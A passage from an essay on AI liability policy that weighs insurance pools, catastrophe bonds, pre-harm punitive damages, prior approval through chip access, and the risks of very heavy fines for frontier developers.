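**Insurance** would give the developer a backer with more money. If the law required $10 billion of cover, an insurer would need to charge at least $100 million for a one-in-a-hundred risk. A developer that could show it had taken the precaution should pay far less, so the precaution would clearly be worth $5 million.

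Ordinary insurers may not be able to cover an AI catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a non-profit company that they own, as American nuclear operators do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to monitor their safety. Developers could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If the losses would still bankrupt the company responsible, the rest of the industry would share the remaining bill.

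Insurance works only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and an insured company has less reason to be careful if its premium doesn't reflect its behaviour. Competitors who inspect each other's safety practices might learn trade secrets or agree to go easy on one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines "charity hazard", the tendency to buy too little insurance when one expects a rescue. A developer that considers itself too big to fail might expect the government to pay, although a legal requirement to buy cover would at least prevent it from going uninsured.

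**Liability before harm occurs**, such as a fine for skipping a precaution, makes a developer pay for creating a risk while it still has money. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed another version, in which courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was running a much larger risk. If a $1 million accident came from a flaw that also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, the court could add $10 million for that risk.

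Two experts might easily disagree about the one-in-a-thousand figure by a factor of a hundred, which would put the extra damages anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. A fine for breaking a clear rule requires such an estimate only once, when the legislature sets the amount. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes disagreement about how closely AI liability should follow the model used for other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power. Some writers would use a different legal tool for each kind of harm, which seems sensible because a hacked chatbot and an escaped model cause damage in such different ways.

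**Prior approval** requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before training or releasing a model, as a drug company must before selling a drug. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could make access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining such a scheme, so that only developers who accept oversight could train potentially risky systems. Other developers couldn't treat a fine as a licence fee, because they wouldn't have the chips.

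Approval requires a regulator that can judge whether a model is safe, and the best-informed people mostly work for the developers. It also delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. Rules based on computing power become outdated as training gets cheaper, and the California report criticises relying on that measure alone. Drug regulators face some of the same problems, and few people conclude that fines should replace approval for new drugs. But a drug's risks are easier to measure in a trial than those of a general-purpose model.

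### Can fines be too heavy?

If fines of 3 per cent can fail, a legislature might consider 15 or 30 per cent. Critics of very heavy fines worry first that developers will hide violations. A developer will stay silent about a violation if it expects a $300 million fine for a violation it reports and only a 20 per cent chance of the same fine for one it doesn't.

A discount can fix this without weakening deterrence. If the fine for companies that report themselves is slightly below $60 million, reporting costs less on average than hiding, and the developer still expects to lose about $60 million either way (ignoring the delay). American aviation authorities go further and usually waive the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA, because they value learning about near-misses more than collecting fines. AI companies will want firm assurances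 before they trust such a discount, especially since California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told investigators.

Heavy fines can also make companies too cautious. If a developer can't tell what "adequate" safeguards are and a mistake might cost it $1.5 billion, it may hold back a model that would have helped doctors or programmers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that no system can prevent every failure, which makes it hard for regulators to justify harsh penalties for an isolated one. This is a good argument against heavy fines for breaching a vague standard, but a much weaker one against heavy fines for breaching duties that a company can be sure of meeting, such as carrying out an assessment and publishing the result.

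A company could also leave the market. Suppose the developer with $10 billion in turnover earns 5 per cent of it, or $500 million, in the EU. A fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be $300 million, which is 60 per cent of its annual EU revenue and probably more than its EU profit. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer its new multimodal AI models in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. But a developer that intends to comply has much less to fear, and few large companies would give up hundreds of millions of customers to avoid a fine they don't expect to pay. If a company did leave rather than comply, its product would no longer expose Europeans to ordinary harms such as bad medical advice. They could still be hurt by a catastrophe that crosses borders, though, and would have lost both the product and their influence over its safety.

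Small developers complain instead that large rivals can afford lawyers and survive a fine. Revenue scaling reduces this advantage, although the AI Act's fixed €15 million ceiling for small model providers counteracts that effect. A lower ceiling would help small developers, but it would also let a small company pay a modest fine and keep selling a dangerous model. Regulators can avoid that choice by relying on withdrawal orders, since even a rich company can't pay to keep a withdrawn model on sale.

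Finally, courts might block very large fines. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. In 1998 the Supreme Court stopped the government from confiscating $357,144 from Hosep Bajakajian, who had tried to take the money out of the country without declaring it. The cash was legally his and the failure to report it had done little harm, so the Court found the punishment grossly disproportional to the offence. An AI developer fined $1 billion for not filing a safety report would cite that case. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids disproportionate penalties.

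Regulators could reply that a missing safety report can hide a risk to thousands of lives, whereas Bajakajian's cash endangered nobody. They would find it harder to defend multiplying a fine by five because they catch only one violation in five, since the company in court didn't cause the other four to go unpunished. Better detection makes that multiplication unnecessary. If the regulator caught every skipped assessment and collected the fine within a year, anything above $220 million would deter the developer in the example. The AI Act already allows a fine of that size, which is 2.2 per cent of the developer's turnover.
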